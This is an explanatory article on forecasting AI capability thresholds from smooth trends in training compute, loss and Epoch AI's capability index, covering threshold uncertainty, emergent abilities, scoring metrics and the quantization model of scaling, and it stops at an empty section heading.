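# Smooth AI trends and the dating of capability thresholds

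## What the trends measure and which events people want to date

AI forecasts often start from quantities that have changed at a fairly steady rate for years, such as the computation used to train a model, the accuracy of its predictions, and its test results. It is easy to extend such a trend to estimate next year's value. But governments, employers and AI developers mostly want to know when something will happen, such as when AI will be able to do a certain job. To date that event from the trend, a forecaster also needs its *threshold*, the level of the measured quantity at which the event becomes possible or occurs. Forecasters disagree about how useful a smooth trend is when nobody knows the threshold.

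### From computation to a capability index

A language model learns by predicting text. Its developers run it over a long sequence of *tokens* (words or fragments of words) and keep adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so one pass of a model with 1.5 billion parameters over 23 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, the largest known training run as of mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than two million times as much. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown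 about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four- to sixfold), and attributes the growth to more chips working in parallel, longer training runs and better processors.

When a developer disclosed too little to count a model's compute directly, Epoch AI has sometimes estimated its compute from its test scores. Those estimates can't be used as evidence of how compute affects test scores.

Methods improve too, so a given number of operations achieves more than it used to. *Effective compute* adjusts for this by counting the operations the same result would have needed with the methods of a reference year. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* cites a 2022 estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved roughly every nine months. If language models improved at that pace,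 a factor of 2.5 a year, and raw compute grew fivefold a year, effective compute would grow twelve- or thirteenfold a year. This is probably too high, since researchers can tune a method to one test, and Epoch warns that a rate from a single narrow task overstates general progress.

A model predicts text better with more effective compute. Its *loss*, also reported as log-perplexity, measures its average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 reached 0.91 (40%), and a recent model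 0.76 (47%). OpenAI measured all of these on its own internal code, and the figures would differ on other text or with another way of splitting text into tokens.

Predicting the next token in OpenAI's codebase isn't useful in itself. To find out what a model can do, researchers give it *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A *benchmark score* is usually the share that the model gets right. The same model can look strong or weak at mathematics depending on the benchmark. In Epoch AI's data, one version of GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, scored 78% on mock papers for an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder collection of problems. Epoch also finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which good models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them.

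A *capability index* avoids this problem by giving each model one number, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index used 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes estimating every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty at the same time, with an S-shaped curve linking ability to expected score. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The version of GPT-5 mini with the 78% and 19% scores is at 142, which Epoch AI calls "an abstract number" until someone converts it back into expected scores on particular tests. Epoch AI describes combining benchmarks in this way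 as an early attempt.

### How smooth the trends are

The classic case of a smooth trend is the one that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 between compute and loss. They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and fitted this formula:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the tokens and the vocabulary. The formula assumes ample data and a model of the best size for the compute available. It is a *power law*, which means that multiplying the compute by a given factor always changes the loss by the same proportion. Ten times the compute reduces the loss to 89% of its previous value, a hundred times reduces it to 79%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. The trend is "smooth" in the sense that the points fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and in this study they did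 so over eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end, though they noted that the line must flatten before the loss reaches zero, because text is never wholly predictable. OpenAI still doesn't know how low the loss can go.

The power law relates loss to compute, not to time. If compute grew fivefold a year and nothing else changed, the loss should fall by about 8% a year. But in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, observed that the loss of OpenAI's models barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and only then began to drop quickly. GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5.2 scored 153. Mowshowitz credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to training after the prediction stage and to *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before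 they answer. Such reasoning makes a model far more capable but doesn't lower its loss. None of this refutes the power law, but it does mean that loss can fail to reflect large gains in ability.

The index has followed a more regular trend when plotted against time. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and found a rise of 14 points a year. At that rate, the 20-point gap between the two anchor models takes about 17 months to cover. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which put the start of the fast period in April 2024, found a rise of about 15 points a year after that date and about 8 before.

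As those figures imply, the line has a kink. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. Extending their line from early 2025 would have given a record of about 144 in June 2026, but the actual record was 162. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes of curve on four measures of ability, judging each curve by how well it predicted later models. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Those three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth measure, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

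Another kink may be coming. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch's trend line from September was at about 168 for that month, and the top of its 90% prediction band was at about 174. The six-point gap is roughly five months of growth at the trend rate. One model isn't enough to tell whether the slope has changed or the score is ordinary scatter around the line.

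The line is also straight partly because of the choice of scale. A step from 130 to 140 equals a step from 150 to 160 only within Epoch's statistical model, and spacing the scale differently would bend the line. However, Epoch uses no dates or compute figures in its calculation, so the method does not force the index to rise in a straight line over time.

### Three kinds of event

People first want to know when AI will be able to do a job. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has dated this more or less directly from the trend. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports his view that AI will be able to do huge amounts of white-collar work if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. Programming skill can improve gradually from one model to the next, but an employer saves money only once having a model do a task and checking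 the result costs less than having a person do it. The programmer Simon Willison felt that two models from late 2025 had crossed such a threshold. Willison (2026) wrote that models can get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems become feasible.

An occupation consists of many tasks, and AI's performance need not jump on all of them at the same time. Epoch AI expects average performance across all the tasks in an economy to rise quite smoothly with scale. The date on which AI "can do the job" then depends on how many of the job's tasks it must do and how well.

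Developers and regulators worry about a different event, the point at which a model becomes dangerous in a particular way. Several developers have safety policies that define levels of dangerous ability and require extra safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presents that model as the company's first general-purpose one with the safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 scored 156.5 in March 2026. That is about three months of ordinary progress, and the 90% intervals of the two estimates overlap. (The index measures general ability, so skill at hacking may well have risen faster.) The crossing here comes more from the company's rule than from a change in the model. A safeguard is either on or off, so the company has to choose a level at which to turn it on, and models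 just below that level don't get it.

The largest and vaguest event is *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch's compute-based framework, which dates from the time of GPT-4, gave a 47% probability of this before 2043. Epoch expects the change to come from automating labour. If AI can do most of the important tasks in the economy, growth could speed up at least tenfold, because people can build computers and copy software far more quickly than they can raise and educate children. In one simple model from the same article, growth exceeds 30% a year when software matches the human brain in usefulness per operation and the economy reinvests 45% of its output in computing hardware.

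An economy that sped up like this would still pass through every growth rate in between. Economists treat the change as crossing a threshold partly because their models give very different results once machines can substitute for workers, and partly because a forecast can't be judged right or wrong unless it defines the event. A 47% probability of such a change, for example, is meaningless until someone specifies how large the change must be.

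### The objection and two replies

When OpenAI published its chart of loss, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, responded that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on it (quoted by thezvi). OpenAI acknowledges much the same in its own article about the abilities that appeared as the loss fell.

The general objection is that a smooth trend can show when compute, loss or an index will reach a certain value, but not which value a job, a dangerous ability or an economic transformation requires. Without that value, extending the trend does not date the event, however regular the trend has been.

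Forecasters have two main ways to date such an event. In a *sigmoid fit*, they fit an S-shaped curve, flat near 0% and 100% and steep in between, to scores on a test that stands in for the event, then use the curve to estimate when the score will pass a chosen level. With a *threshold distribution*, they assign a probability to each level of compute or ability where the unknown threshold might lie, then combine these probabilities with the trend to get a probability for each date.

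## How uncertainty about a threshold becomes uncertainty about a date

Written out as an argument, the objection runs like this:

1. A smooth trend shows when some quantity, such as effective compute, will reach a given level.
2. The event happens when that quantity reaches a threshold.
3. To date the event, a forecaster therefore needs the threshold as well as the trend.
4. The trend does not reveal the threshold.
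5. For the events people most want to date, nobody knows the threshold from another source either.
6. So the trend does not date those events.

Researchers have said much of this for years. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) contrasted the smooth fall in loss with abrupt changes in performance on particular tasks, and *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) warned that scaling laws generally predict only the loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, concludes that researchers "cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge".

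Critics can dispute several of the premises. The first assumes that the trend continues, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that extrapolation cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The fourth is slightly overstated, because if the trend passes a level and nothing happens, the threshold must be above that level. But most of the dispute is about the fifth. Forecasters often know something about a threshold without knowing it exactly, and how much that helps depends on how much an error in the threshold shifts the date.

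### The crossing date and its spread

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, so that one unit of x is one order of magnitude. It stands at x₀ today and grows by g units a year. If the event happens when x reaches the threshold θ, the wait in years is the remaining distance divided by the speed:

T = (θ − x₀) / g

The Second Thoughts blog post *AI is Racing Forward* makes the same point with a speedboat that is very fast but still has to cross the Pacific.

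Suppose the forecaster has put the threshold one unit too low. The event then comes 1/g years later than forecast. An error in the growth rate works differently, because it accumulates over the whole wait: if g is higher than expected by a small amount Δg, the event comes about T × Δg / g years earlier. Let σθ and σg be the standard deviations (the typical sizes) of the two errors. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, and the standard deviation of the date is roughly

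√(σθ² + T²σg²) / g

This illustration uses x₀ = 27, a threshold of 30 with a standard deviation of 2, and growth of 1 order of magnitude a year with a standard deviation of 0.2. The threshold is purely illustrative, but the starting point is close to the largest known training run, at 26.7, and the growth rate is realistic. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* puts the growth of effective compute at twelvefold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, while the figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* imply between 1.0 and 1.5.

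The expected wait is 3 years, with a standard deviation of √(4 + 0.36), or about 2.1 years. Nearly all of this spread comes from uncertainty about the threshold. If the forecaster knew the growth rate perfectly, the standard deviation would still be 2 years, so further research on the trend could reduce it by only about a month. If the forecaster knew the threshold but was still as uncertain about the growth rate, the standard deviation would be about 7 months.

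The trend's contribution to the error grows with T. With these standard deviations, it equals the threshold's contribution when the event is 10 years away and exceeds it beyond that. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* criticized Cotra's model for leaving out uncertainty about the trend. The model put the median date for affordable transformative AI at about 2052. Its threshold distribution spanned over 20 orders of magnitude, but it used single best guesses for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending. The comment argued that this made her final distribution too narrow, and that hardware would improve more slowly than she assumed, which would push the date back. A reader replied that adding uncertainty about the trend makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones.

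The speed of growth affects both the date and its precision. Here is the example again with g halved and doubled, keeping its standard deviation at 20% of g:

| Growth (orders of magnitude a year) | Expected wait | Spread with a perfectly known trend | Full spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 years | 4 years | 4.2 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 1.5 years | 1 year | 1.0 years |

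Faster growth brings the date nearer and narrows its spread in years, because x crosses the uncertain range in less time. The forecaster doesn't know the threshold any better, and the spread is still about 70% of the wait in every row.

Slower growth is a real possibility. Epoch AI has argued that compute growth will slow because bigger training runs take longer to prepare and investors will want to see returns before they pay for the next increase in scale. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the length of task that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would double the wait for any given task length.

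The formula is an approximation with two small errors. First, a bell curve centred on 30 with a standard deviation of 2 puts about 7% of the probability below 27, a level that x has already passed without the event. If the forecaster removes that part, the expected wait rises to 3.3 years and the spread due to the threshold falls to about 1.8 years. Second, the formula treats early and late errors alike, but growth of 1.2 brings the crossing half a year forward, to 2.5 years, while growth of 0.8 delays it by nine months. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord reviews several actual forecasts and finds that nearly all of them also have a long tail of late dates. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years away.

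### Three degrees of ignorance

The example so far assumes that the forecaster can describe the threshold with a mean and a standard deviation, but forecasters sometimes know more than that and sometimes less.

If the event is itself a level of the measured quantity, the threshold is known and adds no uncertainty to the date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 30 minutes, and that this task length has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight-hour tasks after four doublings, or 28 months. If the length doubles every four months, as 80,000 Hours reports for the period since 2024, it would take 16 months. The two dates differ only because of the growth rate. However, the safety report adds that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many workplaces, and that the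 test tasks are tidier than real projects. The point at which companies will hand over day-long projects is a different threshold, which nobody has measured.

A forecaster who doesn't know the threshold but can defend a probability distribution for it can use the trend to calculate how likely the event is in each period. In the example, with the growth rate held at 1 and the levels already passed ruled out, the event has about a 10% chance of occurring within one year and a 46% chance within three. These probabilities are a poor substitute for a date, but they may be enough to decide whether to start preparing.

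**Nobody knows how the trend and the event are linked.** The event may depend on a technique that no amount of compute can provide, or on something the trend doesn't measure. σθ is then undefined, so the formula can't be used. Cold Takes, a blog that discussed Cotra's model, noted that transformative AI could take far longer than the model implied if some crucial tasks lack training data, or arrive far sooner if someone finds a better way to design algorithms. The model included neither possibility. Epoch AI has also warned in its newsletter that forecasters mostly extrapolate what is easy to measure instead of what they care about.

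There is too little public data to show how strongly ability depends on compute. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled records on 62 AI systems to forecast ability from compute. Only seven had both a compute estimate and a measured time horizon (the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate). Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems. The time horizons came from METR, an organisation that tests AI on long tasks, and none were available for the 35 systems whose parameters are public. Seven points are too few to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods or changes in the tests. However, the sample was hand-picked, and developers may have much fuller records.

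A model can also be precise about everything except the thresholds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the thresholds for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or broadly competent AI) and superintelligence as inputs to its model. In its reference case without self-improvement, superintelligence takes four times as long to arrive as AGI, partly because its threshold is higher and partly because the model assumes progress gets harder as capability rises. The paper uses expert surveys, with median dates around 2050, only to set an illustrative timescale. Such a model can show how a change in the rate of progress would move the dates, but it can't confirm the dates themselves.

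If the objection is only that nobody can name the year, wide uncertainty about the threshold is enough to support it. A spread of two years on a wait of three is already wide enough, and the safety report's wording claims no more than this. The objection that trends provide almost no information about the date is much stronger, and it holds only if the link between the trend and the capability is itself unknown. Yudkowsky comes close to this view in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which describes dating AGI from biological comparisons as "the trick that never works".

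The stronger claim is hard to defend in full. Someone who gives even odds that effective compute is linked to the event as the example assumes should still put at least 23% on a crossing within three years. To ignore the trend altogether, they would have to be nearly certain there is no link, and it is hard to see what evidence would justify that.

### Tasks that AI can already half do

A forecaster usually knows more about a threshold when AI can already do part of the task. In an essay for Epoch AI, *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argued that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on such tasks, but works poorly for tasks that AI can't do at all or does very badly. The formula helps to explain why. If successive models have scored 20%, 35% and 50% on a test, the scores show how performance responds to x, and a score of 80% is probably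 not far off. If every model has scored zero, the data fit equally well with a threshold just above today's level and one ten orders of magnitude higher.

Erdil cites several forecasts that used the AI of their day to predict what would come next. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, and they expected computers to do best where a programmer could write down rules for every contingency. Deep learning, in which a system learns from examples, soon proved them wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and could not do. It left out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, all of which were prominent AI abilities by 2025.

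He applies the same criticism to a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of American tasks (by share of wages) that language models could affect, and assumed that automation would be profitable for 23% of those and would cut their costs by about 15%. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.7%. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for a better version of current language models, but it leaves out the tasks that AI can't yet do, and he expects most of the economic gains to come from those.

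All of his examples are forecasts that turned out too cautious, so they can't show that extrapolation always errs in that direction. Second Thoughts starts from the same blind spot and concludes that AGI is further away than it looks. A robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming might seem about to win everything, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or played in a team. The tasks nobody has let AI attempt may hide similar obstacles. Untested tasks make σθ larger in the formula, but we can't tell from that alone whether the event will come early or late.

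One could also extrapolate at a higher level. The blog Philosophical Multicore argues that because AI has gained many new abilities within a few years, we should expect it to soon do things it is now bad at. This seems right, but it doesn't identify which ability will come next.

### What a trend gives without a threshold

Even without an estimate of the threshold, a forecaster can sometimes set bounds. The lower bound is the level that x has already reached without the event. One of Epoch AI's models reduces the probability of low thresholds because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. An upper bound can come from estimating the level of x at which a particular method would work. The same model estimates the compute needed to train a system to imitate human reasoning, and treats the result as a soft upper bound, since developers may find a method that needs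 less. If the bounds were 27 and 36 and x kept growing by 1 a year, the event would occur within nine years. The lower bound is safe, but the upper bound depends on the argument that enough compute would suffice.

Erdil bases his ceiling on the human brain. By his estimates, developers can already match its computing speed, the computation it performs over 30 years of life, and on most tasks the data it learns from, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found that algorithm with much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP of search, a ceiling he derives from thermodynamics. He estimates the total computation used for AI so far at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, and spreads the probability of finding a good enough algorithm evenly over the orders of magnitude from there to the ceiling. A thousandfold increase by 2030 covers 3 of the 15 orders of magnitude between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, which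 gives a 20% chance of finding one by then. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong.

The answer depends heavily on the ceiling. If the ceiling were 10⁴⁰, the same growth would cover 3 of 10 orders of magnitude, and the chance would be 30% before halving. Erdil himself thinks 10% is too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

A trend also gives the rate at which AI reaches new levels, and each new level is another chance for the event to happen. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a Coefficient Giving report, bases a forecast on this idea. As Epoch AI explains, one version of his method counts every 1% increase in the largest training run as a trial that could produce AGI. The chance of AGI by a given year is 1 minus the probability that every trial until then fails. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, there are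 about 162 trials a year. If each trial had a 0.1% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of AGI in a year would be 15%. Growth at half that rate on a logarithmic scale would halve the number of trials and lower the chance to about 8%. The trend supplies only the number of trials, so Davidson chooses the starting probability from common sense and comparable cases, then lowers it as trials fail.

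If growth slows, the years before the slowdown probably carry more risk than the years after it. 80,000 Hours argues that spending on compute and research can't keep growing at the current pace much beyond 2030, so AI will either reach roughly AGI by then or improve much more slowly. This leaves out the possibility that a threshold lies just past the point where growth slows. But if g fell from 1 to 0.25 after 2030 and the remaining probability were spread evenly over the levels ahead, the chance of a crossing in any one year would drop to about a quarter of its earlier value.

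## Why abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly

Although the loss falls gradually, successive models have scored no better than chance on many tests until, at some scale, the score shot up. A forecaster therefore can't watch models get slowly better at these tasks and estimate when they will be good enough. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these jumps and called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

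"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots test scores from several families of models against training compute. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3 then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and LaMDA at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Across all the abilities listed, the compute at which an ability appeared ranged from about 9 × 10¹⁹ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These figures aren't fixed, according to the paper, because better training data can lower the compute needed.

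A test score that stays flat as models grow can be misleading. GPT-3 scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suspected the model's design and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same basic design and about eight times the compute.

### Many steps that must all succeed

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰:

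| Success per step | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 50 | 8% |
| 99% | 10 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 95% |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% can take it from almost certain failure on a task with many steps to success more often than not. Someone who saw only whether the model completed the task might think the ability had appeared suddenly.

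The rise is fast but not instantaneous. If the error rate per step started at 10% and halved every year, success on the whole task would go from 0.5% to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73% in successive years. Adding steps delays the rise but doesn't make it much steeper. A 500-step task goes through nearly the same percentages at a tenth of the error rate, so its rise comes about 3.3 years later.

Real mistakes aren't independent. A model that notices and corrects its own errors will succeed more often than the table shows, and a model that lacks one essential skill will fail every time, however reliable it is at everything else.

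### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many emergent abilities were a product of how researchers scored the tests. They used the same calculation, with tokens in place of steps. Even if the chance of getting each token right improves smoothly, the chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right rises abruptly, so scores will jump on a test that gives no credit for four correct digits.

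They checked this by asking four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, scores on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved gradually. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was above chance on exact answers. A small test can easily miss this, because a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

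They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that supplied many of the reported cases. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that counts only the model's top answer, though this may partly reflect how common those metrics are. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the *Brier score*, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. Schaeffer and his co-authors also produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where none had been known, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

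Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and called it "at best an incomplete explanation", since jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right. They did find that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the correct answer was falling while the scores were still at chance. But they couldn't predict from this at what scale the scores would start to rise.

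Multiple-choice scores proved harder to smooth than arithmetic scores. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the score on each question tracked training compute, for five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the probability a model gave to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. The share fell to 40% when they compared the correct answer only with the other options, and fell further when they graded answers as right or wrong. Using the Brier score, which is continuous, did not restore the lost predictability. A model can give the correct option more probability than before and still fail because it gives a wrong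 option even more. Predicting benchmark scores therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options.

*Mirage* and its critics disagree partly about what a smooth score should measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rejects scoring multiple-choice questions by the probability a model gives the correct option, because these questions are meant to test whether the model can tell right options from wrong ones.

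### Skills learned at different points

Abilities could also jump because models really do learn some things all at once. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call *quanta*. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure, and a model either has it or doesn't. They make three assumptions:

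- A model's performance depends on which quanta it has learned.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
- The frequency with which text calls for each quantum follows a power law, so the k-th most common one is needed with probability proportional to k^−(α+1).

If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever text calls for it, a model that has learned the first n quanta has a loss of about

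L(n) = L∞ + A × n^−α

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain after learning everything, and A is a constant. The loss follows a smooth power law even though the model learns each quantum in a single jump, because the jumps are too small to show. According to the formula, the n-th quantum removes a fraction of roughly α/n of the loss that is still avoidable. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of openly available language models. With that value, the thousandth quantum would remove less than 0.01% of the avoidable loss.

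"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" demonstrated the mechanism on artificial data containing 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. Some puzzles appeared far more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell along a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the data were built to suit it.

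The pattern is less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several quanta. That is possible, but gradual learning would produce much the same results. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps, although it predicts the effect of model size well.

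Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) give more direct evidence of hidden jumps in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They grouped examples whose losses changed together during training and found frequent breakthroughs, in both arithmetic and English text, that did not show in the average loss.

If the quantization model is right, the loss indicates how many skills an AI model has learned but not which ones. To predict when a model will learn a particular skill, a forecaster would need to know how often predicting the training data requires it, because a skill that is half as common takes twice as much data to learn. A forecaster could perhaps estimate that frequency for something like three-digit addition, but nobody has a list of the skills that make up a job, let alone their frequencies.

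### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Several recent studies have looked for sudden gains that remain under a continuous score. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines details such as their starting parameters. At many sizes the networks fell into two clusters: some could handle the longer numbers and the rest mostly couldn't. The share of successful networks grew fairly gradually with size. But a researcher who trained only one network at each size could see a sudden jump because the larger one happened to fall in the successful cluster. The clusters remained when the team replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error.

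They found something similar in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers to random values 80 times and trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10% they split into two clusters, and above 20% all of them did about as well as guessing or better. The split at 10% also showed up in the loss, so right-or-wrong scoring didn't create it. A model three times as large had no failing cluster at 10%. The ability was modest, though. The failing copies hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and a model that has can score 25% by guessing, without any knowledge of the subjects.

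Scale may therefore determine only the probability that a model has an ability. A forecaster trying to date the ability would then be unsure whether the next training run will produce it, even if they knew exactly how compute affects performance. This uncertainty should shrink as models grow well past the minimum size, since nearly all runs then succeed.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models as a jump happened. They used ten Pythia training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. The jump came at a different point in each run, on average earlier in larger models, and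 did not happen at all in some small models.

The leaps coincided with new *attention patterns*, which determine which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. When the team copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the leap, it gained most of the ability. This is good evidence of a real change inside the model. However, the tasks were very simple, and a jump during training isn't the same as a jump between one finished model and a larger one.

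The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. The review calls it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

Forecasts can also fail without a sudden jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance jumped, got worse with scale, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend. An average score can hide such changes. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in six tests by difficulty and applied a continuous score. On the hardest questions, performance first fell as models grew, then rose. On the easiest, it rose, fell and then rose steadily. These opposite trends can cancel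 out, leaving the overall score flat until both turn upwards.

### Whether a smoother score solves the problem

Even where the choice of metric fully explains a jump, the jump may be what matters. A company that wants a 50-step job done gets little from a model that completes 49 steps and ruins the result with the other. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that in many practical and policy settings the metric of interest may itself be discontinuous. (They also still saw jumps on MMLU and another benchmark, CommonsenseQA, when they scored models by probability.)

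A forecaster can use both kinds of score by extrapolating the smooth one and converting the result into the other. A model needs an error rate of about 1.4% per step to complete half of its 50-step tasks. If the rate is 10% now and halves every year, the model will reach 1.4% in just under three years. The steepness of the success curve does little to make this date less accurate. Forecasting 98% accuracy per step when the truth is 99% would put task success at 36% instead of 61%, but that large error in the score corresponds to only one year of progress.

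This usually fails at the conversion from accuracy per step to success on the whole job. If the job has 500 critical steps instead of 50, the date moves by 3.3 years. Few real jobs have a known number of critical steps, and it is hard to know how many mistakes the model or a colleague will catch in time. Average accuracy per step can also rise smoothly while one missing skill keeps success on the whole job at zero. So a smoother metric helps a great deal when the forecaster knows how it relates to the finished task. Otherwise, the forecaster still has to find a threshold on the smoother scale.

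### Looking for an ability before it shows

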